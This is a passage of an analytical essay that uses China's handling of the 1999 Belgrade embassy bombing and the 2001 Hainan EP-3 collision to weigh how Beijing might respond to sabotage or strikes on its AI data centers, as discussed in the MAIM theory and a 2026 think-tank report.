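# Chinese crisis behavior after the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing and the 2001 EP-3 collision, and what it implies for an attack on China's AI infrastructure

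## The two incidents and the question of attacks on AI infrastructure

In May 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in April 2001 a US military surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. Chinese citizens died in both incidents, and each set off a dispute between Washington and Beijing that stopped well short of war. Some American analysts now openly discuss whether the United States might one day attack China's AI infrastructure, meaning the data centers, chips, power supply and networks that train and run AI systems. The two incidents are relevant because they are among the few that show how Chinese leaders behave after American forces have done China serious harm. No analyst seems to have published an argument applying these incidents to AI, so any such inference below without a named author is new and untested.

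### Belgrade and Hainan

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than twenty other people. US officials said the CIA had picked the wrong building while looking for a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency, which the Chinese government has never accepted. The acute phase of the crisis lasted about a week, from the first protests at American diplomatic buildings in China on 8 May to 14 May, when President Jiang Zemin took a call from President Bill Clinton. Compensation talks continued until December, when Washington agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy and Beijing agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage to American missions.

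On 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3, a propeller plane that collects electronic signals, collided with a Chinese J-8 fighter over the South China Sea, roughly 110 kilometers from Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The 24 American crew members landed their damaged plane at a military airfield on the island without clearance. Chinese authorities held them for eleven days and released them after the US ambassador delivered a letter that contained the words "very sorry". China returned the disassembled plane in early July.

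### Crisis and near crisis

Neither dispute brought the two countries close to fighting. Swaine's *Understanding the Historical Record*, the opening chapter of a Carnegie Endowment volume on Sino-American crises, classes both as near crises. It starts from the usual American definition of a political-military crisis, in which core interests are at stake, time is short, all sides stand to gain or lose a great deal, and military conflict is possible. In a full crisis, the parties know or believe that there is a threat of significant fighting. In a near crisis, important interests still clash and leaders still have to decide quickly, but there is no realistic probability of war. Swaine classes the Taiwan Strait confrontations of 1954–55, 1958 and 1995–96 as full crises.

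Whether an event is a crisis or a near crisis depends partly on what the governments involved believe, and they can disagree. Swaine notes that many US officials apparently thought the events of 1995–96 were less than a crisis. Near crises can still damage political and economic relations and, in some cases, make a later full crisis more likely.

Under this classification, Belgrade and Hainan are evidence only of how Chinese leaders handle blame, public anger and compensation when neither side expects to fight. An American missile that destroyed a computing site inside China would immediately raise the prospect of fighting, but a covert intrusion that nobody admitted to might not.

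### Who decides in Beijing

In a foreign crisis, the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's small group of top leaders, sets China's overall line. It decides what to demand, how much damage to the relationship to accept and when to take an offer. The committee had seven members in both 1999 and 2001. The Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has authority over significant movements of forces. The Foreign Ministry advises the leaders, issues public statements and conducts the talks. Tang Jiaxuan, the foreign minister in both years, was not even a member of the wider Politburo. American diplomats were therefore negotiating with officials who could pass a proposal up to the leaders but could not accept an important one themselves.

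Jiang Zemin connected these bodies because he was simultaneously Party general secretary, state president and chairman of the Central Military Commission. No serving officer had sat on the Standing Committee since 1997, so Jiang was its main link to the army. The PLA had an advantage when something happened at sea or in the air, because the leaders' first account came largely from its own reports. Swaine includes decision-making structure and the handling of intelligence among six sets of variables that influence how a state behaves in a crisis. How much influence the army had in these two cases is still disputed.

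### Why AI sites are now in question

Until March 2026, data centers faced more danger from hackers and spies than from bombs. That month, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps sent drones against Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The drones damaged the buildings and interrupted their power supply. The Intercept (2026) called it the first deliberate attack on private-sector data centers in military history. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data center of Iran's state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran, according to a *Jerusalem Post* report cited in an article from Georgia Tech. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reports that operators have generally protected data centers against intruders but hardly at all against drones and missiles.

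The Gulf attacks are good evidence that such buildings are easy to hit, but much poorer evidence about a strike on China. They took place during a war that was already under way, the targets provided cloud and banking services, and nothing suggests that the attackers wanted to stop anyone from building a more powerful AI system.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

That last motive comes from a theory older than the Gulf strikes. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Their subject is superintelligence, which Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines as a system that exceeds human capabilities in all strategically important domains.

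The argument is that a state that built such a system alone might gain a lasting military and economic hold over every other state. It might also lose control of the system, which would cause damage beyond its borders. Rivals thus have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails. They can also interfere with it, because a leading AI project depends on large sites with a heavy power supply, which are vulnerable to hackers, insiders and, in the last resort, missiles. Each government knows that the others can do this and expects them to try, so a bid for sole dominance looks futile and each holds back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They claim that the AI superpowers are already in this position because sabotage is so easy.

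They also rank the means of interference by severity. Spying and covert sabotage come early. If these milder measures failed, some leaders might consider a kinetic strike, meaning an attack with bombs, missiles or drones.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in one important way. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and if deterrence works it never has to carry out the threat. MAIM relies on a threat to act first, against a state that has not attacked anyone. If deterrence fails and the sabotage goes ahead, the victim may accept the loss and give up its project, or it may respond with force, in which case the sabotage will have started a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's theory requires the first response to be more likely, and the incidents of 1999 and 2001 are some of the little evidence on how China would respond.

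### The CNAS report of August 2026

The idea moved closer to American policy debate on 27 August 2026, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by Jacob Stokes, deputy director of its Indo-Pacific Security Program, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. The report deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Stokes defines as AI that achieves human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. He declines to judge whether or when AGI will arrive, and asks what would follow if it were imminent or already existed. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, misreads the report as assuming that AGI is inevitable.

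Stokes makes nine recommendations in his summary, and bombing is not one of them. The closest is an exercise in which officials would work through when and how Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. He also recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, and open diplomatic channels on AI with both China and allies. The remaining proposals cover topics such as the balance between near-term and long-term investment in AI and the effects of AGI on society.

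The body of the report considers a "laggard state" that sees its rival reach AGI first. That state could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", in the lines Wilkins quotes. According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news article, this is because states have to some extent come to accept cyberattacks as normal practice below the threshold of war. The last option is kinetic attack, which Stokes says "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk", according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

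The outlets report Stokes's argument differently. Wilkins has him writing that the laggard "could" attempt sabotage, while TechRadar has him saying that the United States "should", and its headline presents a list of options as an instruction. Either the United States or China could be the "laggard" or the "leading state", since Stokes examines phases in which one has AGI and the other does not. TechRadar asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centers.

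Still, Stokes treats strikes as something to plan for. According to the *South China Morning Post*, whose account the Chinese-language site 华侨网 relayed in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), he lists diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures, and the kinetic ones include preventive strikes before China has AGI.

He returned to the subject at an online event on Thursday, 3 September, saying that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other bodies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He compared the task with the early nuclear age, when officials had to learn the physics and then "work backwards from the science to the policy implications". Some news coverage, including Dir.bg's, mixes this remark with the text of the report. It is unclear whether the event was a launch for the report. The only event CNAS advertised for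 that day in its newsletter, *Sharper* (2026), was a debate on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Parts of Stokes's analysis count against the kinetic option. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost. That weakens the motive for a strike, which in the MAIM argument is fear of total defeat. He also allows that AGI's emergence might be gradual and impossible to observe. A president would then have no clear moment to order a preventive attack and no clear proof to justify it afterwards.

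Stokes is also quoted as writing that bombing would cross a threshold never crossed before in relations between the two countries. American bombs did hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but the claim holds if the threshold is a deliberate attack on Chinese soil, and in that respect 1999 is a poor guide. Swaine, writing about crises in general, warns that a fait accompli rests on the assumption that the adversary will be too intimidated or too weakly motivated to resist, and that war might follow rapidly if the assumption is wrong. A preventive strike on a data center would be such a fait accompli, but according to Dir.bg, the report does not consider how China would be likely to respond.

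### American and Chinese reactions

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, told the *South China Morning Post* that strikes on Chinese data centers would risk a shooting war between two nuclear-armed powers. He also said that striking a site because of how China might use it in the future would be extremely reckless. Stokes concedes much of the first objection, since he ranks kinetic attack as the most dangerous choice. The second is more fundamental because it applies even to a strike that stayed limited. The attacker would still be destroying property and perhaps killing people based on a forecast.

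In China the story spread within a day. The article on 华侨网 notes that a think-tank report is not a US government decision, but says such proposals still poison the atmosphere. On the mainland, the portal Sina carried a piece with the same opening, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), credited to the Shanghai news site 观察者网.

The harshest reply appeared in September in Global Times, a newspaper the Communist Party owns through its main organ, *People's Daily*. Its commentaries are a fair guide to the more nationalist side of official opinion, but they are not government statements, and this one does not commit Beijing to anything. It equates talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure with terrorism. It also stresses CNAS's closeness to official Washington, naming Kurt Campbell, a founder of the think tank who later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. It warns that such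 ideas could become policy.

The commentary is vague about what China would do. It says that both countries are nuclear powers, that the meaning of a strike "needs no elaboration", and that "China will not let this fantasy succeed". It does not name any form of retaliation or distinguish cyberattacks from bombing, although that distinction is central to Stokes's account of the risks.

Little is on record about how Beijing would respond to an attack on its AI infrastructure, so any forecast has to rely more on its past conduct. The events of 1999 and 2001 can be read in four ways. One reading is that a few top leaders kept control of both disputes and steered them toward a settlement. A second is that public anger and the army narrowed the leaders' choices, so the outcome was less secure than it looks in hindsight. A third is that Beijing's real response was the weapons it built after the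 talks ended. The fourth and most skeptical is that two incidents outside China, both accidents by Washington's account, reveal little about how China's leaders would respond to a deliberate attack at home.

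## The Belgrade embassy bombing, May to December 1999

Relations between Washington and Beijing were already getting worse before the embassy bombing. NATO had begun its air campaign against Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 without putting the decision to the UN Security Council. On 26 March, China, Russia and Namibia voted there for an immediate halt, but lost by twelve votes to three. Dumbaugh notes in *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (2000), a report for the US Congress, that the Chinese press compared Kosovo with Tibet, Xinjiang and Taiwan. If Chinese leaders had accepted NATO's reasons for intervening in Kosovo, they might have seemed to accept the same reasons for intervening in China.

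Trade was a second grievance. In April, Premier Zhu Rongji went to Washington with unusually generous terms for China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO). President Clinton turned down the offer because he feared opposition in Congress. Fewsmith writes in *China and the WTO* (1999) that Zhu took most of the public criticism, but that nationalist opponents also accused Jiang Zemin of "selling out the country". The two leaders most closely associated with good relations with the United States were therefore already weakened at home when the crisis began.

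### The strike and the first day

The B-2 dropped its bombs at about 5:45 a.m. on Saturday 8 May in Beijing, which was shortly before midnight on 7 May in Belgrade and about 5:45 p.m. in Washington. The bombs killed Shao Yunhuan, of the state news agency Xinhua, and a married couple, Xu Xinghu and Zhu Ying, of the newspaper *Guangming Daily*. American officials said 20 people were injured, while the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing* gives 21 and Dumbaugh gives 27.

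The Chinese government issued its first statement that morning. In the afternoon, Beijing time, Qin Huasun, China's ambassador to the UN, read a government statement to an emergency meeting of the Security Council, which began at 3:43 a.m. in New York. According to the United Nations' record of the meeting, *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest* (1999), he reported three missiles, two dead and two missing. The government condemned the attack as barbaric and a violation of Chinese sovereignty, held NATO responsible and reserved the right to take further measures, without naming any.

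Qin also demanded a NATO investigation and an immediate, unconditional end to the air strikes. The Dutch representative argued that an accident could not count as a breach of diplomatic immunity. Qin replied that the bombing was a blatant violation of international law whether it was deliberate or not. On that view, China could insist on an apology without proving American intent.

Paul Godwin's chapter in Scobell and Wortzel's *Chinese National Security Decisionmaking Under Stress* (2005) describes a meeting of the full Politburo on the morning of 8 May. Godwin reports Jiang's aims there rather than his words. Jiang wanted to keep a working relationship with the United States, because China's development depended on American trade, technology and investment, but he also had to look tough to critics who thought him soft. After considerable debate, the Politburo made five decisions:

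- to condemn the bombing and summon the US ambassador, James Sasser, to receive a protest
- to ask for a special meeting of the Security Council
- to send a plane to Belgrade to bring embassy personnel home
- to provide guidance for organized protests at American missions across China
- to deploy enough police to prevent extreme behavior and keep order

Accounts of Politburo meetings deserve limited trust. Outsiders depend on leaks, interviews and memoirs, and their sources may be defending a reputation. That risk is high here because the leadership disagreed over Jiang's handling of the United States. *Shared Victimhood*, Zhou's study of how the Party newspaper *People's Daily* covered the war, notes that China's diplomatic documents remain closed to researchers and warns that later circumstances may have influenced what Chinese diplomats wrote in their memoirs.

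The five decisions are the most reliable part of the account of the meeting, since Chinese officials visibly carried them out. The timing also fits. China's letter to the Security Council is dated 7 May in New York, so if the date is right, Chinese diplomats wrote it before noon on 8 May in Beijing. This supports the account only moderately, because anyone who invented it later would also have known what the government did. The evidence for motives and arguments is much weaker, because no public event can confirm who argued for what. Any speech that a leaked account attributes to Jiang is at best a secondhand paraphrase.

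### The protests of 8 to 12 May

Demonstrations began on the afternoon of 8 May, a few hours after the government's first statement. Crowds gathered at the American embassy in Beijing, at the consulates in Shanghai, Guangzhou, Chengdu and Shenyang, and at the missions of Britain and other NATO countries. People also marched in cities with no American mission, including Nanjing, Xiamen and Lanzhou.

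The authorities helped the protesters from the start. Buses carried university students to the embassy district in Beijing while police and soldiers looked on. It is unclear which office ordered the buses. According to Zhou, *People's Daily* reported on 9 May that local police had permitted all the demonstrations it described. The Chinese government has always called the protests spontaneous. Godwin accepts that the anger was genuine but thinks the authorities were regulating and using it, which seems the best reading of the evidence. Why they allowed the protests is disputed.

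On the first evening, the crowd outside the embassy grew as buses took students back to their campuses, and people threw rocks, paint bombs and the occasional petrol bomb over the walls. Sasser and his staff thought the police had lost control. Early on Sunday 9 May, they began destroying sensitive documents because they feared the crowd would break in.

Protesters significantly damaged the Beijing embassy and trapped Sasser and other diplomats inside for several days. They burned the consul general's residence in Chengdu and tried to burn the consulate in Guangzhou, though the damage in Guangzhou and Shanghai was minor. Stanley Roth, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, told a Senate committee on 27 May that no American had died or been seriously injured. He said that China had failed for several days to meet its obligation to protect American diplomats, but he did not accuse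 the government of ordering the violence. His testimony appears in USC's *The Effects on US-China Relations of the Accidental Bombing* (1999).

Vice President Hu Jintao, whom many expected to succeed Jiang, addressed the country on television on 9 May. In the extract that the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs later published, he named the five cities with American missions as places where students and citizens had demonstrated. He said that the government "firmly supports and protects" all lawful protest, but told people to keep order and not to overreact or disturb society. People could therefore march, hold rallies and send letters of protest with the government's approval, but they could no longer claim that approval for throwing petrol bombs. *More Than Bombing Roils the Waters of U.S.-Sino Relations*, a Los Angeles Times analysis from the same week, described the leaders' choice of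 Hu instead of Jiang or Zhu for this task as telling.

On Monday 10 May the authorities tightened control of the protests. Buses again brought students to the embassy, along with government employees, but everyone now had to show proof of permission to demonstrate, and officials supervised them closely. That morning's newspapers accused the United States of criminal acts, apparently to keep public anger high, but a commentary in *People's Daily* told people to follow the Party's leadership, safeguard stability and stick to their jobs. Zhou finds that *People's Daily* also began to count discussions and interviews as forms of protest, and quoted students who wanted to study hard for the sake of the motherland.

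Thousands marched on Monday and a few hundred on Tuesday, and the demonstrations ended on Wednesday 12 May. The authorities appear to have wound them down mainly by controlling who could attend and by changing the official message.

That Wednesday a government plane brought the wounded and the ashes of the dead back to Beijing, and American missions in China flew their flags at half-staff. On 13 May, Jiang spoke at a ceremony for the returning staff. He accused the United States of using its economic and military strength to practice "hegemonism and power politics", and said that China would not be bullied. But he also said that building up the country was the central task, and that this required social stability and further opening to the outside world. From that day, mourning for the three journalists became the main theme in *People's Daily*. The paper went on to print articles for and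 against a confrontational policy toward Washington, which Godwin takes as a sign that the leaders were still arguing.

### The demands and suspensions of 10 May

On the afternoon of 10 May, Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan gave Sasser four demands, which did not yet include compensation. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) lists them: the United States and NATO were to apologize openly and officially to the Chinese government, the Chinese people and the victims' families; investigate the attack thoroughly; promptly disclose the detailed results; and severely punish those responsible.

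Beijing separately sought an end to the air strikes, which Qin had demanded at the UN two days earlier. It threatened to veto any UN peace plan for Yugoslavia unless NATO stopped bombing, but never used the veto. On 10 June, when the air campaign ended, the Security Council voted on Resolution 1244, which set the terms for Kosovo after the war, and China was the only member to abstain.

On the day it made the four demands, Beijing also announced that it was postponing high-level military contacts and consultations on non-proliferation, arms control and international security, and suspending the dialogue on human rights. In the following weeks it also stopped allowing American warships to visit Hong Kong. China gave up little by taking most of these steps. The subjects Roth said Washington hoped to continue discussing included missile technology controls and China's human rights record, areas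 where the United States was mostly asking China to change its behavior.

China's 10 May list of suspensions did not include trade, investment or diplomatic relations. Its ambassador, Li Zhaoxing, stayed in Washington and met Clinton at the White House that week. The Los Angeles Times noted that talks on joining the WTO were not suspended either and took this as a sign that Beijing had not ruled out further cooperation.

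In practice the WTO talks did stop. Roth told the Senate that they had been "on hold at China's insistence" since the bombing. The two accounts are compatible, since Beijing could refuse to negotiate without publicly breaking off the talks. A formal suspension would have required a formal decision to resume, which would have been awkward for leaders already under attack for being soft. The two governments reached a WTO agreement in November, a month before they settled the claim for the embassy building.

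Some observers suspected that Beijing was using the bombing as leverage. Yates, in *No Concessions to China After the Mistaken Embassy Bombing* (1999), cites reports that China had suggested easier terms for its WTO entry. Wagener, in *Die Bombardierung der chinesischen Botschaft in Belgrad* (2000), concludes that China's leaders saw the destruction of the embassy as an opportunity they could use for political ends. Roth said publicly that American standards on trade, human rights, Tibet and non-proliferation would not change because of the bombing or China's reaction to it.

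### American apologies and Chinese news coverage

American officials began apologizing within hours. Sasser went to the Foreign Ministry on the morning of 8 May to apologize and offer condolences. At the Security Council that afternoon, the American representative, Peter Burleigh, said he was deeply sorry if NATO was responsible, then blamed the whole crisis on the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright took a letter to the Chinese embassy in Washington on Saturday night, already Sunday in Beijing. The State Department's *Albright Apologizes for Accidental Bombing of China Embassy* summarizes the letter, in which she apologized but also wrote that NATO's mission would continue. Clinton also defended the air campaign when he wrote to Jiang on 9 May. Chinese officials who considered the war illegal were unlikely to see an apology as complete when it came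 with a defense of the war.

The two sides disagree on when Clinton first apologized. Godwin describes Clinton's letter as an apology, but the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs records it as an expression of regrets and condolences, and its chronology omits Albright's letter. On the Chinese account, Clinton first apologized publicly on 10 May, American time, when he opened a White House meeting on youth violence by saying, "I apologize, I regret this."

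The public in China heard about the American apologies late:

| Beijing date | What American officials said or did | What Chinese media reported |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Sasser apologizes at the Foreign Ministry. Burleigh expresses conditional regret at the UN. | Television shows Yugoslav rescuers with wounded and weeping survivors. |
| 9 May | Clinton's remarks of 8 May, American time, call the bombing a tragic mistake. Albright delivers her letter and Clinton writes to Jiang. | *People's Daily* puts the bombing and the government's statement on its front page and reports protests with police permission. |
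| 10 May | Clinton apologizes in public, late on 10 May or early on 11 May in Beijing. | Newspapers accuse the United States of criminal acts. *People's Daily* reports Hu's warning against overreaction. |
| 11 May | | State media publicize the apologies for the first time. *People's Daily* tones them down and puts them on page 6, among reports of foreign condemnation. |
| 12–13 May | American missions fly their flags at half-staff. | Coverage turns from protest to mourning. |
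| 14 May | Clinton signs a condolence book in Washington and speaks to Jiang by telephone. | |

Sasser's apology went unreported for about three days, and protesters did their worst damage in that time. Clinton's public apology was reported much sooner, probably within a day. Dumbaugh notes that some Western press accounts blamed the delayed reporting for part of the public anger, and Roth made the same complaint in the Senate. This is plausible, but people already convinced that the bombing was deliberate might have been just as angry after reading an apology.

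The U.S. Institute of Peace (USIP 2019), which Congress founded, partly blames Washington, calling its response slow and insufficient. That criticism hardly applies to the first apologies, which came on the day of the bombing. It applies better to the explanation, which took almost six weeks, though Beijing caused part of that delay.

### The telephone call of 14 May

Clinton reportedly tried to telephone Jiang several times in the days after the bombing, but Chinese officials would not put him through. Jiang finally took a call on the night of 14 May, after the ceremony for the dead and two days after the protests had ended. In Washington, Roth called the delay "inexplicable".

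The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000) gives Beijing's version of the conversation. Clinton expressed regrets and condolences and promised to investigate, to let the Chinese people know the truth as soon as possible, and to send a personal envoy to Beijing with the findings. Jiang replied that he had noted the president's renewed apology, but did not say he accepted it. He called the demonstrations reasonable and told Clinton that the bombing had damaged relations, but added that China had always valued better ties with the United States.

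Jiang ended by saying that the "pressing need" was a full investigation and the prompt publication of its results. He mentioned China's other demands only in general terms, and the ministry's account does not record him specifically asking for punishment. Washington could satisfy his immediate request with a report and a visit.

The Security Council adopted a statement on the bombing the same day. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the statement condemned the attack, but the phrases Godwin quotes are milder. In them, the Council expressed "profound regrets" and "deep sorrow" and took note of the apologies from NATO members.

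### The American explanation

The envoy was Thomas Pickering, the under secretary of state for political affairs, who presented the findings in Beijing on 16 June (the American text is dated 17 June). He had been ready to travel in late May or early June, but Beijing put him off, which Godwin suggests was probably because its leaders were still divided. American officials also had doubts about the trip. A declassified CIA memo, *Delegation to Go to Beijing Regarding Chinese Embassy Belgrade Bombing* (2009), records a discussion about whether to offer compensation and shows that nobody from the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies volunteered to go with Pickering. Both eventually sent officials.

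Pickering, in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), described three failures, the first of which was in locating the target. In March, CIA officers began to consider bombing the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, the Yugoslav arms-procurement agency. They had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but precision bombs need exact coordinates, and none of their three maps showed the building. An intelligence officer therefore estimated its position from three buildings about a mile away whose addresses were known. The officer drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti and wrongly assumed that the house numbers there followed the same sequence. The US military teaches this method for finding distant points on the ground, but Pickering called it totally inappropriate for aiming bombs. It led the officer to the Chinese embassy, about 300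 meters from the real headquarters.

The second failure was that the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the Chinese embassy at the address across the city that it had left in 1996, even though American officials had visited the new building several times. NATO's no-strike list had the same outdated address, so checking the target against it did not reveal the mistake.

The third failure was in the review. Officers in Europe and at the Pentagon considered the target's military value, how best to attack it and the risk to nearby buildings. They did not ask whether its location was correct, and nobody consulted people who knew Belgrade. One intelligence officer suspected that the coordinates marked the wrong building, though not that it was an embassy. Missed phone calls and a lack of follow-up kept the warning from senior commanders, and the officer was still checking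 when the bombs fell.

The bombs worked as designed but were aimed at the wrong address. Berwald notes in *Discourses of Sociotechnical Error and Accuracy in U.S. and PRC News Media* (2025) that this was the first war in which American forces used this type of satellite-guided bomb, which was supposed to allow a more responsible way of fighting. Later reports added that this was the only target the CIA selected in the 78-day campaign, so the agency's mistake did not come from a routine it had practiced during the war.

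Pickering's account was more detailed than the first American explanations and differed from them. On 10 May Defense Secretary William Cohen had blamed outdated maps and problems verifying targets. Pickering said the cause was not solely a map error and admitted that some early public statements had been "confused and contradictory". The new version put more blame on the United States, but officials who already doubted Washington could see the change as further reason to do so.

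The Chinese government rejected the explanation at once. Its officials argued that the United States must have known where the embassy was, and found it inconceivable that every check had failed. They repeated the demand for punishment and added a demand for prompt and adequate compensation.

### Compensation and discipline

According to the *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (1999), Pickering offered immediate payments to the injured and to the families of the dead. He said compensation for the embassy building was more complicated because demonstrators had damaged American missions in China. The two governments then dealt with casualties first and property later.

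On 30 July, after two rounds of talks in Beijing, the two governments agreed that the United States would pay $4.5 million for the casualties. It transferred the money from Defense Department funds on 25 August. American officials insisted on calling this a "voluntary humanitarian payment" because they did not want to admit legal liability, while the Chinese government called it compensation. They could agree on the sum because neither government had to accept the other's description of it.

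The property agreements followed on 16 December. The United States agreed to pay $28 million for a comparable new building in Belgrade, temporary housing for the staff, and lost antiques, furnishings and technical equipment. Congress had to approve the money and had not yet done so in April 2000. China's payment of $2.87 million for the American missions depended on the American payment.

Each government could present the December deal as it wished. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reached Agreement on Compensation for the Bombing* (2000) reports the $28 million but does not mention any payment by China. It also acknowledges that American and NATO leaders had apologized publicly, and credits China's stern representations for this. On the American side, Dumbaugh writes that the agreement covered all future claims and presumed that China would make no further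 demand for an explanation, an apology or punishment. But when the Chinese spokesman Zhu Bangzao announced the deal, he again called for a thorough investigation and severe punishment.

The CIA disciplined its staff only in April 2000, when it dismissed one intelligence officer and reprimanded six managers. Pickering briefed the Chinese ambassador on 8 April. The Associated Press' *China Still Unappeased on Embassy Bombing* (2000) reported that Zhu called the American explanation "hard for people to believe" and again demanded punishment. The American government considered the matter closed. China had settled the financial claims without accepting the explanation, and it continued to demand punishment with little prospect of getting it.

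| Chinese demand | What the United States granted | When |
|---|---|---|
| Open and official apology | Apologies from the ambassador, the secretary of state and the president, including one by Clinton in public | 8–14 May 1999 |
| Complete and thorough investigation | An internal investigation, whose conclusions Beijing rejected | Findings presented on 16 June 1999 |
| Prompt disclosure of detailed results | A briefing for the Chinese government, then publication of the text | 16 June and 6 July 1999 |
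| Severe punishment of those responsible | One dismissal and six reprimands at the CIA, which Beijing considered inadequate | April 2000 |
| Compensation for casualties (added in June) | $4.5 million, without any admission of liability | Agreed 30 July, paid 25 August 1999 |
| Compensation for the embassy (added in June) | $28 million, subject to a vote in Congress; China to pay $2.87 million for American missions | Agreed 16 December 1999 |

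## The Hainan collision, April to July 2001

Relations between Washington and Beijing had partly recovered by early 2001. George W. Bush had called China a strategic competitor while running for president, but he received Vice Premier Qian Qichen at the White House on 22 March. Tang (2009), in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States*, recalls that Bush told Qian he meant to visit Shanghai and Beijing in October. An American plane and a Chinese fighter collided ten days after the meeting.

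### Close interceptions, December 2000 to March 2001

For about fifty years, American planes had flown along China's coast to collect electronic signals, and Chinese fighters regularly went up to watch them. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) cites a press report that the American flights increased in the second half of 2000, to four or five a week. Chinese pilots then began to fly much closer. In April 2000 the Pentagon had described fighters keeping several kilometers from an American plane. From December 2000 it counted 44 interceptions, six within 30 feet and two within 10.

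Washington formally protested on 28 December. Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, sent a second warning through the defense attaché in Beijing a few weeks before the collision. Blair says in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part I* (2026), a collection of interviews and memoir extracts, that he never learned whether the warning went beyond the officers who received it.

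The increase in American flights and risk-taking by particular pilots are more likely causes of the closer flying than retaliation by Beijing for the defection of a senior Chinese officer, Xu Junping. The close interceptions began in mid-December, before Xu reportedly defected at the end of that month. The Pentagon said the dangerous flying happened only to the south of China, where a naval air unit on Hainan intercepted the American planes. If Beijing had ordered a general campaign, units on the east coast would probably have flown the same way.

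American crews already knew Wang Wei, one of the Hainan pilots, by sight. Wang, who was 33, had flown close enough to an EP-3 to show its crew a sheet of paper with his e-mail address. His widow's memoir, quoted in The Wire China, includes a 1989 letter in which he called impatience one of his major flaws.

### The collision and the landing

On 1 April Wang and a second pilot, Zhao Yu, intercepted an EP-3 that had flown from Kadena, an American air base on Okinawa. The EP-3's pilot, Lieutenant Shane Osborn, says he was already heading home on autopilot. Wang made two close passes. On the third, at 9:07 a.m., he came up under the left wing too fast and raised his fighter's nose to slow down, which lifted it into the EP-3's outer propeller. The propeller cut the fighter in two, and the wreckage tore off the EP-3's nose. The American plane rolled over and fell thousands of feet before Osborn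 regained control.

The Chinese government said the two planes were flying side by side, 400 meters apart, when the EP-3 suddenly turned into Wang's. The Congressional Research Service considered this implausible, because a jet fighter at that distance should easily have been able to avoid a slow propeller plane. The American version depends heavily on the crew's testimony, but it fits the photographs and video of earlier interceptions.

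The crew destroyed what equipment they could and threw secret papers out of the plane. They sent distress calls, received no answer, and landed at 9:33 at Lingshui, the base from which Wang had taken off. Armed soldiers surrounded them. Osborn also claims that Zhao asked for permission to shoot the EP-3 down and that his superiors refused, but Osborn does not say how he knows. He thinks the crew's survival helped prevent something worse, since Americans might otherwise have believed China had shot the plane down.

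The two governments disagreed over whether the American flight was legal. By China's measurement, the planes collided about 104 kilometers (56 nautical miles) from Hainan. That is outside China's territorial waters, which extend 12 nautical miles, but inside its exclusive economic zone, where a coastal state controls fishing and other resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore. The United States held that any plane had the right to fly through the zone, while China argued that spying from there abused that right. Shen Dingli, who ran the foreign affairs office at Fudan University in Shanghai in 2001, told The Wire China that international law prohibited neither the American reconnaissance nor the Chinese interception.

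China's complaint about the landing was fairly weak, because custom generally allows an aircraft in distress to land. Its claim that it could search the plane and question the crew was stronger. American officials said the EP-3 was immune from inspection, but the law on that point was unsettled.

### The first silence from Beijing

The US embassy began calling the Foreign Ministry on Sunday morning but could not get through. Darryl Johnson, a State Department official in Washington who chaired the daily conference calls on the crisis, later heard that most of China's leaders had been out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. His account appears in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), from an archive of interviews with American diplomats.

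Blair's command announced the collision on its website at 3 p.m. Beijing time, six hours after it happened. Years later, Tang still complained that the notice did not mention the Chinese plane or its pilot. China announced the collision about 13 hours after it happened.

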